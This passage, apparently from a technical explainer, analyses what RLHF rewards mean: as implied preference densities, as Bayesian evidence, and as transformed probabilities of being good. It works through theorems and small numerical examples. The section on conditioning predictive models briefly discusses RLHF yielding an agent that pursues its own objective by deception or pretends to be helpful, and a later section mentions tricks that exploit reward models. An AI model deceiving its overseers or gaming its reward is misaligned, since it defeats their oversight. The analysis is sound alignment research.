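Dividing by p*(y) p*(y′) gives exp(r(y)) / p*(y) = exp(r(y′)) / p*(y′). Since this holds for every pair, the ratio is the same number K for all answers, and r(y) = log p*(y) + log K. The probabilities add up to one, so K is the sum of exp(r) over all answers, which is 13 in the running example.

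This result holds however developers choose the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. In pretraining, a language model learns a distribution from samples drawn from it. But here the answers can come from the reference policy or any other source, and the annotator's choices among them still determine p*.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the theorem on a case simple enough to plot. Each "answer" was a number between −10 and 10, and p* had two humps, a narrow one around −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a broad one around 2.5 with 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers uniformly at random, simulated an annotator who followed Luce's rule, and fitted a small neural network as the reward model. After scaling, exp(r) closely matched both humps.

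The simulated annotator was built to obey Luce's rule, so the experiment tests whether training finds the minimum, not whether people choose this way. The experiment also had plenty of data for a one-dimensional problem. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that for real text, the number of possible sentences vastly exceeds the number of comparisons anyone could collect, and they leave open how preference training works as well as it does.

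The narrow hump is taller, so the reward is highest at −2.5 and the annotator picks −2.5 over 2.5 in 73% of comparisons. Yet 60% of samples from p* fall in the wider hump. Each comparison depends only on the density of p* at the two points compared, whereas the share of samples from a region also depends on the region's width.

If exp(r) is already a distribution over answers, a separate policy is unnecessary. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest defining the reward as log π(y), the log-probability of the answer under the language model, so that minimising the loss gives π = p* directly. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already built a training method on this idea in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. They tested it on one prompt with two possible answers. The starting model gave the second answer 23% of the time, and the simulated population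 favoured it one third of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered the second answer's probability, and a heavier penalty at best kept it near 23%, while their method raised it to one third.

### Sampling from people's heads

The density reading comes from psychology, where researchers used choices to measure what people believe. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, wanted to know which objects people associate with a category, such as the range of shapes that count as a giraffe. They adapted Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for drawing samples from a distribution by taking random steps. At each step, the procedure proposes a change to the current object and accepts it with a probability that makes the chain visit each object, in the long run, as often as the distribution requires. One valid acceptance probability is

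p(new) / (p(new) + p(current))

This is Luce's rule for two options. If a person follows it when repeatedly choosing between the current object and a proposed one, their choices eventually become samples from their own distribution.

Sanborn and Griffiths also give a reason to expect the rule. A person sees two objects and knows that one comes from category c and the other from some background distribution. If either object is equally likely beforehand to be the one from c, and the background distribution gives both about the same probability, Bayes' rule says that the first object comes from c with probability

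p(x₁ | c) / (p(x₁ | c) + p(x₂ | c))

People often choose each option with the probability they assign to its being correct, a pattern called probability matching. Their choices then follow Luce's rule with p* equal to p(x | c).

To test this, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people to distinguish farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. The participants then repeatedly judged which of two fish came from the farm. The analysis covered 40 people in four groups, trained on bell curves with different means and spreads. The average heights in the samples matched the trained averages well. Groups trained on wider curves also produced more spread-out samples, although the spreads tended to exceed the trained ones.

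Errors in perceiving the fish could explain the excess, but so could a more general choice rule that raises each probability to a power γ. People with γ above 1 choose the more probable option more consistently than probability matching predicts, and people with γ below 1 choose it less consistently. Fitting the choices then recovers p*^γ, which has its peaks in the same places as p* but the wrong spread. In the running example, choices that fit 9:3:1 could come from p* or from its square, and in the second case p* would be 52%, 30% and 17%. The experimenters could detect such an error with the fish because they had set the distribution, but developers haven't trained annotators on a known distribution that they could compare the choices with.

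### Other choice rules and DPO

Luce's rule is only one way for a distribution to produce choices. Dumoulin and colleagues generalise it to a family of rules:

P(y beats y′) = σ(Ω(y) − Ω(y′)), where Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y)

The function f, which must be positive, sets how strongly an answer's log-probability affects the choice, and g adds any other influence. Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0. The paper's second theorem is that if the loss uses the same f and g as the annotator, with the policy π in place of p*, then π = p* at the minimum.

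As in the earlier proof, matching every choice probability forces the annotator's Ω and the model's Ω to differ by a constant C, so p*(y) = π(y) exp(C / f(y)). If C were positive, every p*(y) would exceed π(y), and if C were negative, every p*(y) would be smaller. Both p* and π sum to one, so C must be zero.

DPO belongs to this family, with f = β and g = −β log π_ref. What DPO learns therefore depends on how the annotator chooses. Suppose annotators discount whatever the reference policy already does well, such as fluent writing, and judge only the improvement on it. Their choices could then follow the same equation, and DPO would recover p*. If they follow Luce's rule instead, matching the choice probabilities gives

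π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β)

which is the reference policy multiplied by a sharpened or flattened version of p*. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this formula in their one-dimensional setting with β at 1, 4 and 16.

Comparisons can't show which assumption is right, because both kinds of annotator produce the same percentages in them. With the earlier reference policy that favours C (10% A, 30% B and 60% C), DPO at β = 1 gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%. If annotators follow Luce's rule, this policy differs from their implicit distribution, which is still 69%, 23% and 8%. If they judge improvements, the policy matches their implicit distribution.

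### Why length breaks the plain rule

A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each token (a fragment of text). Long sentences therefore have much lower probabilities than short ones, even in a model that nearly always produces long sentences.

Suppose there are ten choices for each word, which gives 10^10 possible ten-word sentences and 10^30 possible thirty-word sentences. A distribution puts 99.9% of its probability on the long sentences and 0.1% on the short ones, spread evenly within each group. Each long sentence then has a probability of about 10^−30, and each short one 10^−13. Under Luce's rule, an annotator with this distribution would almost never choose a long sentence over a short one, even though nearly every sample from the distribution is long.

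Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. They trained three models on sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of English text: one on sentences of up to 20 tokens, one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and one on all sentences under 50 tokens. They then used each model as the implicit distribution of a simulated annotator. The table gives the chance that each annotator prefers a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer to one of 30 or more.

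| Sentences the annotator's model learned from | Luce's rule | Length-normalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 100% | 100% |
| All lengths | 99% | 36% |
| Long only | 97% | 5% |

The length-normalised rule replaces p*(y) with p*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so length alone no longer lowers a sentence's score. Under this rule, the annotator whose model learned only from long sentences nearly always chooses long ones. Real annotators slightly favour longer answers, which is hard to reconcile with the plain rule if p* resembles a language model.

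The length-normalised rule belongs to the wider family, with f = 1/|y|, so training can still recover p*. But the learned reward is now the average log-probability per token plus a constant, not a log-density. If A, B and C are the only answers and each is ten tokens long, a reward gap of 1.099 per token makes one answer 3^10 times as probable as another. p* then gives A more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 69% under Luce's rule for the same comparisons.

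### Eighteen ways to say C

Rewording causes trouble for a similar reason. Suppose answer C can be phrased in 18 ways that annotators treat as the same answer, so any two phrasings tie. A beats each phrasing in 90% of comparisons, and B beats each in 75%. Rewards of log 9 for A, log 3 for B and 0 for each phrasing of C fit these comparisons exactly. But exp(r) then sums to 9 + 3 + 18 = 30, so a policy that samples in proportion to exp(r) gives A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. With only one phrasing, C would appear 8% of the time, even though annotators' preferences among the three answers are the same in both cases.

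Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, prove a general version of this for training methods that treat the policy's log-probability as the reward, including one that three of them helped develop. In their example, 60% of people favour an idea with 10 phrasings and 40% favour an idea with n phrasings. When annotators compare one phrasing of each, the trained policy makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The first idea's total probability is then 15 / (15 + n). This equals 60%, the share of people who favour the first idea, when n is 10, but it falls to 13% when n is 100 and approaches zero as n grows.

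They expect this to push real models towards long answers. If one idea takes ten words to express and another takes a thousand, the second has far more equivalent phrasings. An annotator who doesn't care about length would give every phrasing of either idea the same reward, so sampling from exp(r) would nearly always produce a long one.

Gérard Debreu raised the underlying problem in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*). Later writers usually use buses instead, and Gul and colleagues give a version with numbers. A traveller chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. Offered three buses of different colours and the train, the traveller should still take a bus 60% of the time, or 20% for each colour.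 Luce's rule gives each bus 1.5 times the train's value, so it predicts that the traveller will take a bus 82% of the time.

Debreu's objection concerns choices from sets of more than two options. Pairwise comparisons can follow Luce's rule exactly even when choices from larger sets violate it, as in a model Blavatskyy constructs. Annotators in RLHF usually compare two answers at a time, so the Bradley–Terry model may describe their choices well. But a policy that samples from exp(r) acts like an annotator who sees every possible answer at once and picks one by Luce's rule, and duplicates cause trouble in choices from such large sets.

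The extra phrasings gain so much because the random utility model gives each one independent noise, so 18 phrasings of C have 18 separate chances of a high score. The best of 18 such draws has the distribution of a single draw shifted up by ln 18, or 2.890, which exceeds A's lead of 2.197. Independent noise would be reasonable for 18 different answers, but whatever makes an annotator like one phrasing of an answer on a given day also makes them like the others, so the 18 phrasings share the same noise and amount to one draw.

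Gul and colleagues repair Luce's rule by having the chooser first pick an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then an option that has it. If annotators first choose between the contents of A, B and C in the ratio 9:3:1 and then choose a phrasing, C's total share stays at about 8% however many phrasings it has. It is difficult to decide what counts as the same attribute. Gul and colleagues insist that this depends on the chooser and must be inferred from observed choices. For example, two phrasings that look alike to one annotator may differ in tone to another.

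### Why a utility escapes, and how a reference policy helps

Rewording does not affect a policy that maximises utility. Every phrasing of C has a utility of 0 and A has 2.197, so the best policy still always gives A. A lottery's expected utility depends on the total chance of receiving C's content, which stays the same when divided among 18 phrasings. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 10 phrasings of the popular idea and 100 of the other, reward maximisation and DPO both settled on the popular idea when annotators compared pairs.

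This protection depends on the learned rewards being right, and duplicates can distort them, for example through the format of the questions. Suppose each annotator picks from a list with two phrasings of the popular idea and one of the other. The 60% who favour the popular idea split their votes evenly, so each of its phrasings gets 30% while the other idea gets 40%, and a model fitted by Luce's rule gives the less popular idea the higher reward. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Their simulated annotators favoured GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance.

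Duplicates can also distort rewards learned from pairs if the Bradley–Terry model fits badly. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the fitted model wrongly ranked E above D. Adding an exact copy of D and again comparing every pair equally often gives D's comparisons more weight. The fitted rewards become 0.82 for D and its copy and 0.80 for E, so D now ranks above E. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a method robust to approximate clones if adding near-copies of existing answers does not significantly change the learned reward function. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), standard Bradley–Terry reward learning does not have this property.

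A policy that samples can avoid the problem of rewording too, with the right reference policy. Under the KL-regularised objective, each phrasing starts with its probability under that policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of A, B and C one third of the probability and divides C's third equally among its 18 phrasings, with 1/54 each. At β = 1, the weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)), added up over phrasings, are

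- A: 9 × 1/3 = 3
- B: 3 × 1/3 = 1
- C: 18 × 1 × 1/54 = 1/3

The ratio is 9:3:1 again, and C returns to 8%. The number of phrasings has no effect because they all have the same reward, so only their combined probability under the reference policy matters. The number would still matter if the reference policy gave every string the same probability. A pretrained language model does better because it learns how often people write each phrasing, and a third of the probability remains a third however many phrasings share it. However, if people express C more often than A, the reference policy will favour C.

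The density reading can make this repair by adopting the choice rule behind DPO, in which annotators judge each answer relative to the reference policy. A phrasing of C can then have a very low p* without losing more comparisons, because its probability under the reference policy is also low. Dividing by that probability also cancels the length penalty. But r is now the logarithm of a ratio between two distributions, and p* depends on a reference policy that the annotators may never have seen. If the developer replaces the reference policy, the same choices imply a different p*.

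### Is p* more than the choices rewritten?

For a finite list of answers, any annotator whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model has an implicit preference distribution in the minimal sense that we can compute one, by dividing each answer's exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over the list. The theorem guarantees that training finds this distribution, but it gives no reason to think that the annotator had a distribution in mind.

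The wider family of choice rules makes this worse. Choose any distribution p that gives every answer some probability, and set f = 1 and g = r − log p. Then Ω equals r, and the rule reproduces the annotator's choices exactly, with p as the implicit distribution. In the running example, p could assign 98% to C and 1% each to A and B. Such a g is contrived, but we can't rule it out from the comparisons. To argue for any particular p*, we therefore need reasons to believe in a particular choice rule. Dumoulin and colleagues call this essentially an empirical question, and grant that p* might not be a good policy even if training recovers it.

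If the distribution exists apart from the comparisons, it should also predict something else. If it described choices from longer lists, Luce's rule would extend to them, but Debreu's example shows why the rule fails when some options are near-copies. If it described what annotators would write themselves, developers could collect the annotators' own answers and check whether A, B and C appear in the ratio 9:3:1. In research on beliefs, a high density already has a meaning, which is that the person finds a value probable. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a method for learning flexible densities from comparisons and applies it to what people believe.

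A developer could give p* a similar meaning by asking annotators which of two answers a careful expert wrote. The Bayesian argument of Sanborn and Griffiths would then apply, and p* would be the annotator's belief about how experts answer, which the developer could check against answers from actual experts. Asking which answer is better provides no such check. An annotator who never wants B may still choose it over A a quarter of the time because the two are hard to tell apart.

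## The reward as evidence in a Bayesian update

Unlike the density reading, the evidence reading does not require annotators to have a probability distribution over answers. It starts from the reference policy, which is already such a distribution, and uses the reward only to revise it. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood up to a constant factor, and the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is the posterior.

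A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to sum to one. Here the hypotheses are answers. The table shows the update at β = 1 for the reference policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%.

| Answer | Prior | exp(r) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
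| A | 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| B | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| C | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 25% |

A probability can't be 9, but only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the posterior, so we can subtract 2.197 from every reward to make the likelihoods 1, 1/3 and 1/9. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley assume from the start that rewards are never above zero. They then define a yes-or-no variable O, which is true of an answer with probability exp(r) when β = 1. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, O means "this text is inoffensive", and the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

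We can sample from the posterior in the table without training. We draw an answer from the reference policy and keep it with probability 1 if it is A, 1/3 if it is B and 1/9 if it is C. Otherwise we discard it and draw again. We keep about 27% of draws, and of those, 37.5% are A, 37.5% are B and 25% are C.

Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihoods and changes the posterior to 71%, 24% and 5%. Updating twice at β = 1, with the first posterior as the second prior, gives the same result. Halving β therefore counts the same evidence twice, which would be a mistake if the developer had seen it only once.

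### Deriving the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley derive the KL-regularised objective, including its KL penalty, from the inference problem, whereas the opening proof took the objective as given and found its maximum. They set β = 1, but their derivation works for any β if O is true of an answer with probability exp(r/β).

Suppose we learn that O is true. Before we knew the answer, the probability of this was

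p(O) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

which is the normalising constant Z(x). For any policy π that gives every answer some probability, we can multiply and divide each term by π(y | x):

log p(O) = log Σ π(y | x) · [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average under π. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Hence

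log p(O) ≥ Σ π(y | x) log [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x)]

and the right-hand side is now the expected reward divided by β, minus KL(π ‖ π_ref). That is the KL-regularised objective divided by β. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound. Raising it by adjusting π is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute.

The bound falls short by KL(π ‖ posterior), which is the opening proof's result in Bayesian terms:

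objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ posterior)

In the example, with the original rewards and β = 1, log Z is 0.875. For every policy, the last two columns of the table below add up to this number, apart from rounding.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | KL from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (10%, 30%, 60%) | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.326 |
| Posterior (37.5%, 37.5%, 25%) | 1.236 | 0.360 | 0.875 | 0 |
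| Always A | 2.197 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 0.981 |

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to compare training methods. Since log Z is the same for every policy, a higher reward minus penalty means a policy is closer to the posterior, even when the posterior can't be computed.

The exponential form of the best policy predates RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. The paper also gives the condition for this result, that the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is finite. This is always true if the number of possible answers is finite or the reward has an upper bound.

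### Inference or reinforcement learning?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that inference explains why the method works, while reinforcement learning does not. They call their argument a double dissociation because it considers reward maximisation and divergence minimisation each without the other. A language model trained to maximise reward without a divergence term collapses onto a few texts. Minimising divergence without reinforcement learning works well, and their main example is generative distributional control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021.

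GDC also trains a model towards a target distribution, but it minimises KL(target ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ target). That divergence averages over answers drawn from the target, not from the policy, so it isn't an expected reward under the policy. GDC still gets results comparable to those of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training also minimises KL(target ‖ π), with the distribution of the training data as the target.

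Korbak, Perez and Buckley accept that one can write the KL-regularised objective as an expected reward by using

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + β log [π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x)]

But r′ changes whenever the policy does, and reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose it. They conclude that calling the method "reinforcement learning" only redescribes what it does.

One reply is that "Bayesian inference" is a redescription too, because the two forms of the objective are equal for every policy. They therefore have the same optimum and rank all other policies the same way. Someone who reads r as a utility and stays near the reference policy because the reward model is unreliable elsewhere will choose the same 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. GDC's success shows that the target is good and that more than one algorithm can approach it, but not whether the target is good because it is a posterior or because it balances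 value against caution. The collapse of unpenalised training shows that the penalty matters, which both sides accept.

A different argument does challenge the utility reading. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, observes that a KL penalty makes preferences over policies non-linear in mixtures. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, answering uniformly and always answering A both score 1.099. Choosing between these policies by a fair coin toss gives A two thirds of the time and B and C one sixth each, and this mixture scores 1.417. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a coin toss between two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either one, so the KL-penalized objective can't be an expected utility over answers. A defender of the utility reading must treat r alone as the utility and justify the penalty separately, whereas the Bayesian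 derivation yields both terms.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing training settings. They also admit that it doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

The readings also stop agreeing when the reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) works out the Bayesian case, where we average the likelihood over the possible rewards. An answer with uncertain reward then counts as if its reward were

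β log E[exp(r/β)]

which is never less than the mean. Suppose a new answer is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 2.197. Its expected reward is 1.099, so a maximiser of expected utility values it the same as B. Its average likelihood at β = 1 is proportional to (1 + 9)/2 = 5, compared with 3 for B, so the Bayesian update favours the uncertain answer. This optimism seems undesirable when the uncertainty comes from a poorly trained reward model.

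### Defining the target and reaching it

The Bayesian description is useful in practice whether or not it explains why RLHF works. Korbak, Perez and Buckley divide alignment into modelling, where the developer defines the distribution the model should have, and inference, where an algorithm approximates it. If the results are bad, either the chosen distribution doesn't capture what people want or the algorithm approximates it poorly, and these problems need different remedies.

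A developer can also define the target without a learned reward. To stop a model from swearing, they can give every text that contains a swear word a likelihood of 0 and every other text a likelihood of 1. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. A developer can reach a given target by changing the model's parameters with variational inference, or by selecting among the unchanged model's outputs with filtering or another sampling method.

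*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies a sampling method to agents built on language models whose parameters the developer can't access. It runs 15 attempts at a task in parallel. At certain steps it drops attempts with low predicted rewards and duplicates those with high ones, which moves the collection towards the posterior. With GPT-4.1-mini on TextCraft, a crafting game, the best of the 15 attempts scored 0.852 on average, compared with 0.728 for the best of 15 independent attempts. With the stronger GPT-5.1, the method scored lower than independent attempts, at 0.790 against 0.889, perhaps because it dropped promising attempts too early. Because these scores count only the best attempt, the results test Bayesian inference as a way to search for high rewards. They don't show that a sample from the posterior is the right final output.

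### Conditioning a predictive model

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, bases a safety proposal on the evidence reading. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text that its sources would contain. A prompt conditions the prediction on certain words having appeared. Reinforcement learning could condition it on something less direct, such as the text meeting some criterion, even if nobody can write that text in advance. A weaker KL penalty produces a stronger update, and with no penalty the model treats the evidence as certain.

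The proposal depends on RLHF producing a predictive model with a condition imposed on it, rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and describe it as "plausible, but uncertain". If it is true, developers can choose a condition they believe is safe and then look for a reward that imposes it. If training has produced an agent with its own objective, changing the condition gives no assurance of safety, because the agent may keep pursuing that objective, possibly by deception.

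Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, separates the claim that the best policy is a posterior from the stronger claim that the policies we get in practice are conditional models. The proof about the optimum supports only the first claim. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way the stronger claim could be false. A model that predicts a helpful person needs some machinery for planning towards goals. Further training could preserve that machinery, put it in direct control of the output and discard the rest of what the model uses for prediction. They suggest mixing pretraining data into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, so that the model must remain a good general predictor.

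In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), RLHF models writing their own text put nearly all the next-token probability on a single token, more so than models without RLHF. But a true posterior can also be this concentrated if β is small or the rewards differ greatly. A sharper test would compare two answers with equal rewards. By Bayes' rule, their relative probability should be the same as in the reference policy. Hubinger and colleagues note that RLHF models often settle on one rewarding way of answering and neglect others that may be equally good, which departs from the formula.

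Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be unclear which condition a reward imposes. A reward for helpfulness is consistent with predicting either a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. The size of the reward matters too. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the reward is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and they equate maximising it with conditioning on the image containing a cat. With a KL penalty, however, the update multiplies the weight of cat images by exp(1/β). If 1% of images contained a cat before training, the share rises to only 2.7% at β = 1, but to 99.6% at β = 0.1.

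If the reward were the logarithm of the probability that the image contains a cat, an image that certainly contains no cat would have a reward of minus infinity, and at β = 1 the update would be exactly equivalent to conditioning on the image containing a cat. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Where that isn't possible, they suggest at least using a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

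Korbak's thesis gives two further reasons to think of alignment as conditioning. First, human-written text contains much information about what people value, so staying close to the prior protects against a badly chosen reward. Second, one stage's posterior can be the next stage's prior, so pretraining, fine-tuning, RLHF and later corrections can each add evidence about human preferences. This sequential updating works only to the extent that each stage's evidence is new. Training two stages on the same comparisons would count them twice, as halving β does.

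### Which event has been observed?

A Bayesian update conditions on an event, but so far O has been defined only as an event whose likelihood is exp(r/β). For this reason, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalised Bayes update.

Ortega asks when the update is literally Bayesian, meaning that prior and posterior both come from one joint distribution over answers and evidence. The reward, measured from a suitable baseline for each prompt and divided by β, must then equal

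log [posterior probability of y / prior probability of y]

In the example, these logarithms (the rewards minus log Z) are 1.322 for A, 0.223 for B and −0.875 for C. For a finite list of answers, we can always meet this condition if we are free to invent the event. The condition is harder to meet once we specify the event, because the event's probabilities then determine the rewards.

With preference data, the observed event can be a well-defined one: an annotator prefers the answer to a fixed reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this event is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. The exponential exp(r(x, y) − r_ref) gives the odds of the event, so using it as the likelihood puts odds where Bayes' rule requires a probability.

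If B is the reference answer, A beats it with probability 0.75, another copy of B with probability 0.5, and C with probability 0.25. With a uniform prior, the posterior probabilities of A, B and C are then 50%, 33% and 17%, whereas exp(r) gives 69%, 23% and 8%. The table shows how the posterior depends on the reference answer, again with a uniform prior and β = 1.

| Observed event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
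| Beats C | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Beats B | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Beats A | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Beats an answer with a reward of 7 | 69% | 23% | 8% |

In the last row, even A wins less than 1% of the time, and for such small probabilities the odds and the probability are nearly equal. So exp(r) approximates the likelihood of a real event, that the answer beats one far better than A, B or C. Standard RLHF updates as if every answer had won such a comparison, although a developer may only want answers that are good enough.

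### Rewarding the probability of being good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, build a training method on the event of beating a reference answer. They call an answer "good" if it does so, and aim for the policy

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The KL-regularised objective produces this policy if the reward is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means replacing r with

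u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Far below the reference answer, u rises almost one for one with r. Above it, u flattens towards zero, because an answer that nearly always wins can't become much more likely to win. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference answer 99% of the time with one that does so 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on r multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies it by only 1.01. If the reference answer is already good, people may hardly notice the difference, and a reward model may be unable to measure it.

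Subtracting r_ref, the reward of the reference answer, is essential because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and the subtraction fixes that constant. Adding 5 to every reward has no effect on the usual posterior. But without the subtraction, it would raise the three answers' rewards to 7.197, 6.099 and 5, whose log-sigmoids are all close to zero, so a uniform prior would barely change.

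Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, which have 44,000 and 42,000 examples respectively. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters and used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many KL weights. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the 85th percentile of the model's rewards before PPO, estimated from 64 sampled answers per prompt.

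Two judges not used in training, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2, both rated the models trained on u above those trained on r at every distance from the reference policy. Training on u also produced fewer answers with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. The answers relied less on tricks that raise the learned reward, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

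In a further test on helpfulness, subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref gave worse results than the raw reward. These results support the combination Wang and colleagues derived, but a defender of the utility reading could also have chosen it by arguing that the value of an answer levels off once it is good enough. Wang and colleagues themselves call u a utility and say that Bradley–Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities.

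### Good on every count

Developers often add up separate rewards for several qualities, sometimes with weights. Adding raw rewards lets an excellent score on one quality make up for a bad score on another. Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both, with each score measured relative to its reference answer. The raw sums are 4 and 2, so the first answer ranks higher.

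Reading the rewards as evidence leads to a different sum. If the event is that the answer is good by every criterion, and the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Wang and colleagues therefore sum the transformed rewards.

| Answer | Raw sum | Chance helpful | Chance harmless | Chance of both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
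| (6, −2) | 4 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | −2.13 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 53.4% | −0.63 |

The second answer now ranks clearly higher. This order doesn't depend on the assumption of independence, which is a strong one, since an annotator in a generous mood may approve of both qualities at once. However the judgements are related, the first answer can be good on both counts at most 11.9% of the time, and the second must be good on both at least 46% of the time. With closer scores, the relation between the judgements could change the order.

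Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. They counted an answer as a success only if the larger reward model scored it above the median answer of the model before PPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better in PPO and also when they drew up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. Its answers also had more balanced scores on the two qualities. The advantage appeared even when the policy stayed close to its starting point and had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to requiring both qualities.

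The transformed sum has no weights, but developers still have to decide how much each quality matters when they choose its reference answer. A lower-scoring reference answer makes a quality easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the others. For PPO, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 75th percentile for helpfulness, because the best weighting of the raw rewards had favoured helpfulness by 0.6 to 0.4.

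## What the size of a reward means

Training code often shifts or rescales rewards before using them to update a policy. Whether this does harm depends on what the reward represents. A cardinal utility keeps its meaning when its unit changes, but a log-likelihood has a fixed unit, because doubling it squares the likelihood. The table shows what four operations do under each reading if β stays the same.

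| Operation | Utility reading | Density reading | Evidence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all rewards for one prompt | Same ranking of policies | Same distribution | Same posterior |
| Double every reward | Same utility in a smaller unit | A more concentrated distribution, which contradicts the comparisons | The same evidence counted twice |
| Double the rewards for one prompt | That prompt counts twice as much against others | As above, for that prompt | As above, for that prompt |
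| Apply an increasing function | Same best answer, but gambles may change order | Same order of probabilities, different distribution | Same order of likelihoods, different posterior |

Of these operations, only adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt is harmless under every reading. Adding 5, for example, raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by 5, because a policy's probabilities sum to one. A policy also can't gain by seeking out that prompt, since users decide what to ask. The constant does have to be fixed before a log-sigmoid transformation. Raheja and Pochhi call the Bradley–Terry reward "scale-free" on the grounds that choices depend only on differences between rewards. That justifies ignoring shifts but not changes of scale, since doubling the rewards also doubles the differences.

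### Doubling every reward

Doubling the rewards gives 4.394 for A, 2.197 for B and 0 for C. The policies in the table use a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often.

| | Original rewards | Doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising policy | Always A | Always A |
| KL-regularised policy at β = 1 | A 69%, B 23%, C 8% | A 89%, B 10%, C 1% |
| Predicted share choosing A over B | 75% | 90% |
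| Predicted share choosing A over C | 90% | 99% |
| Average loss on comparisons of A and B | 0.562 | 0.655 |

The reward-maximising policy stays the same because A still has the highest reward. The KL-regularised policy changes exactly as it would if β fell to 0.5, since

2 × (expected reward) − β KL = 2 × [expected reward − (β/2) KL]

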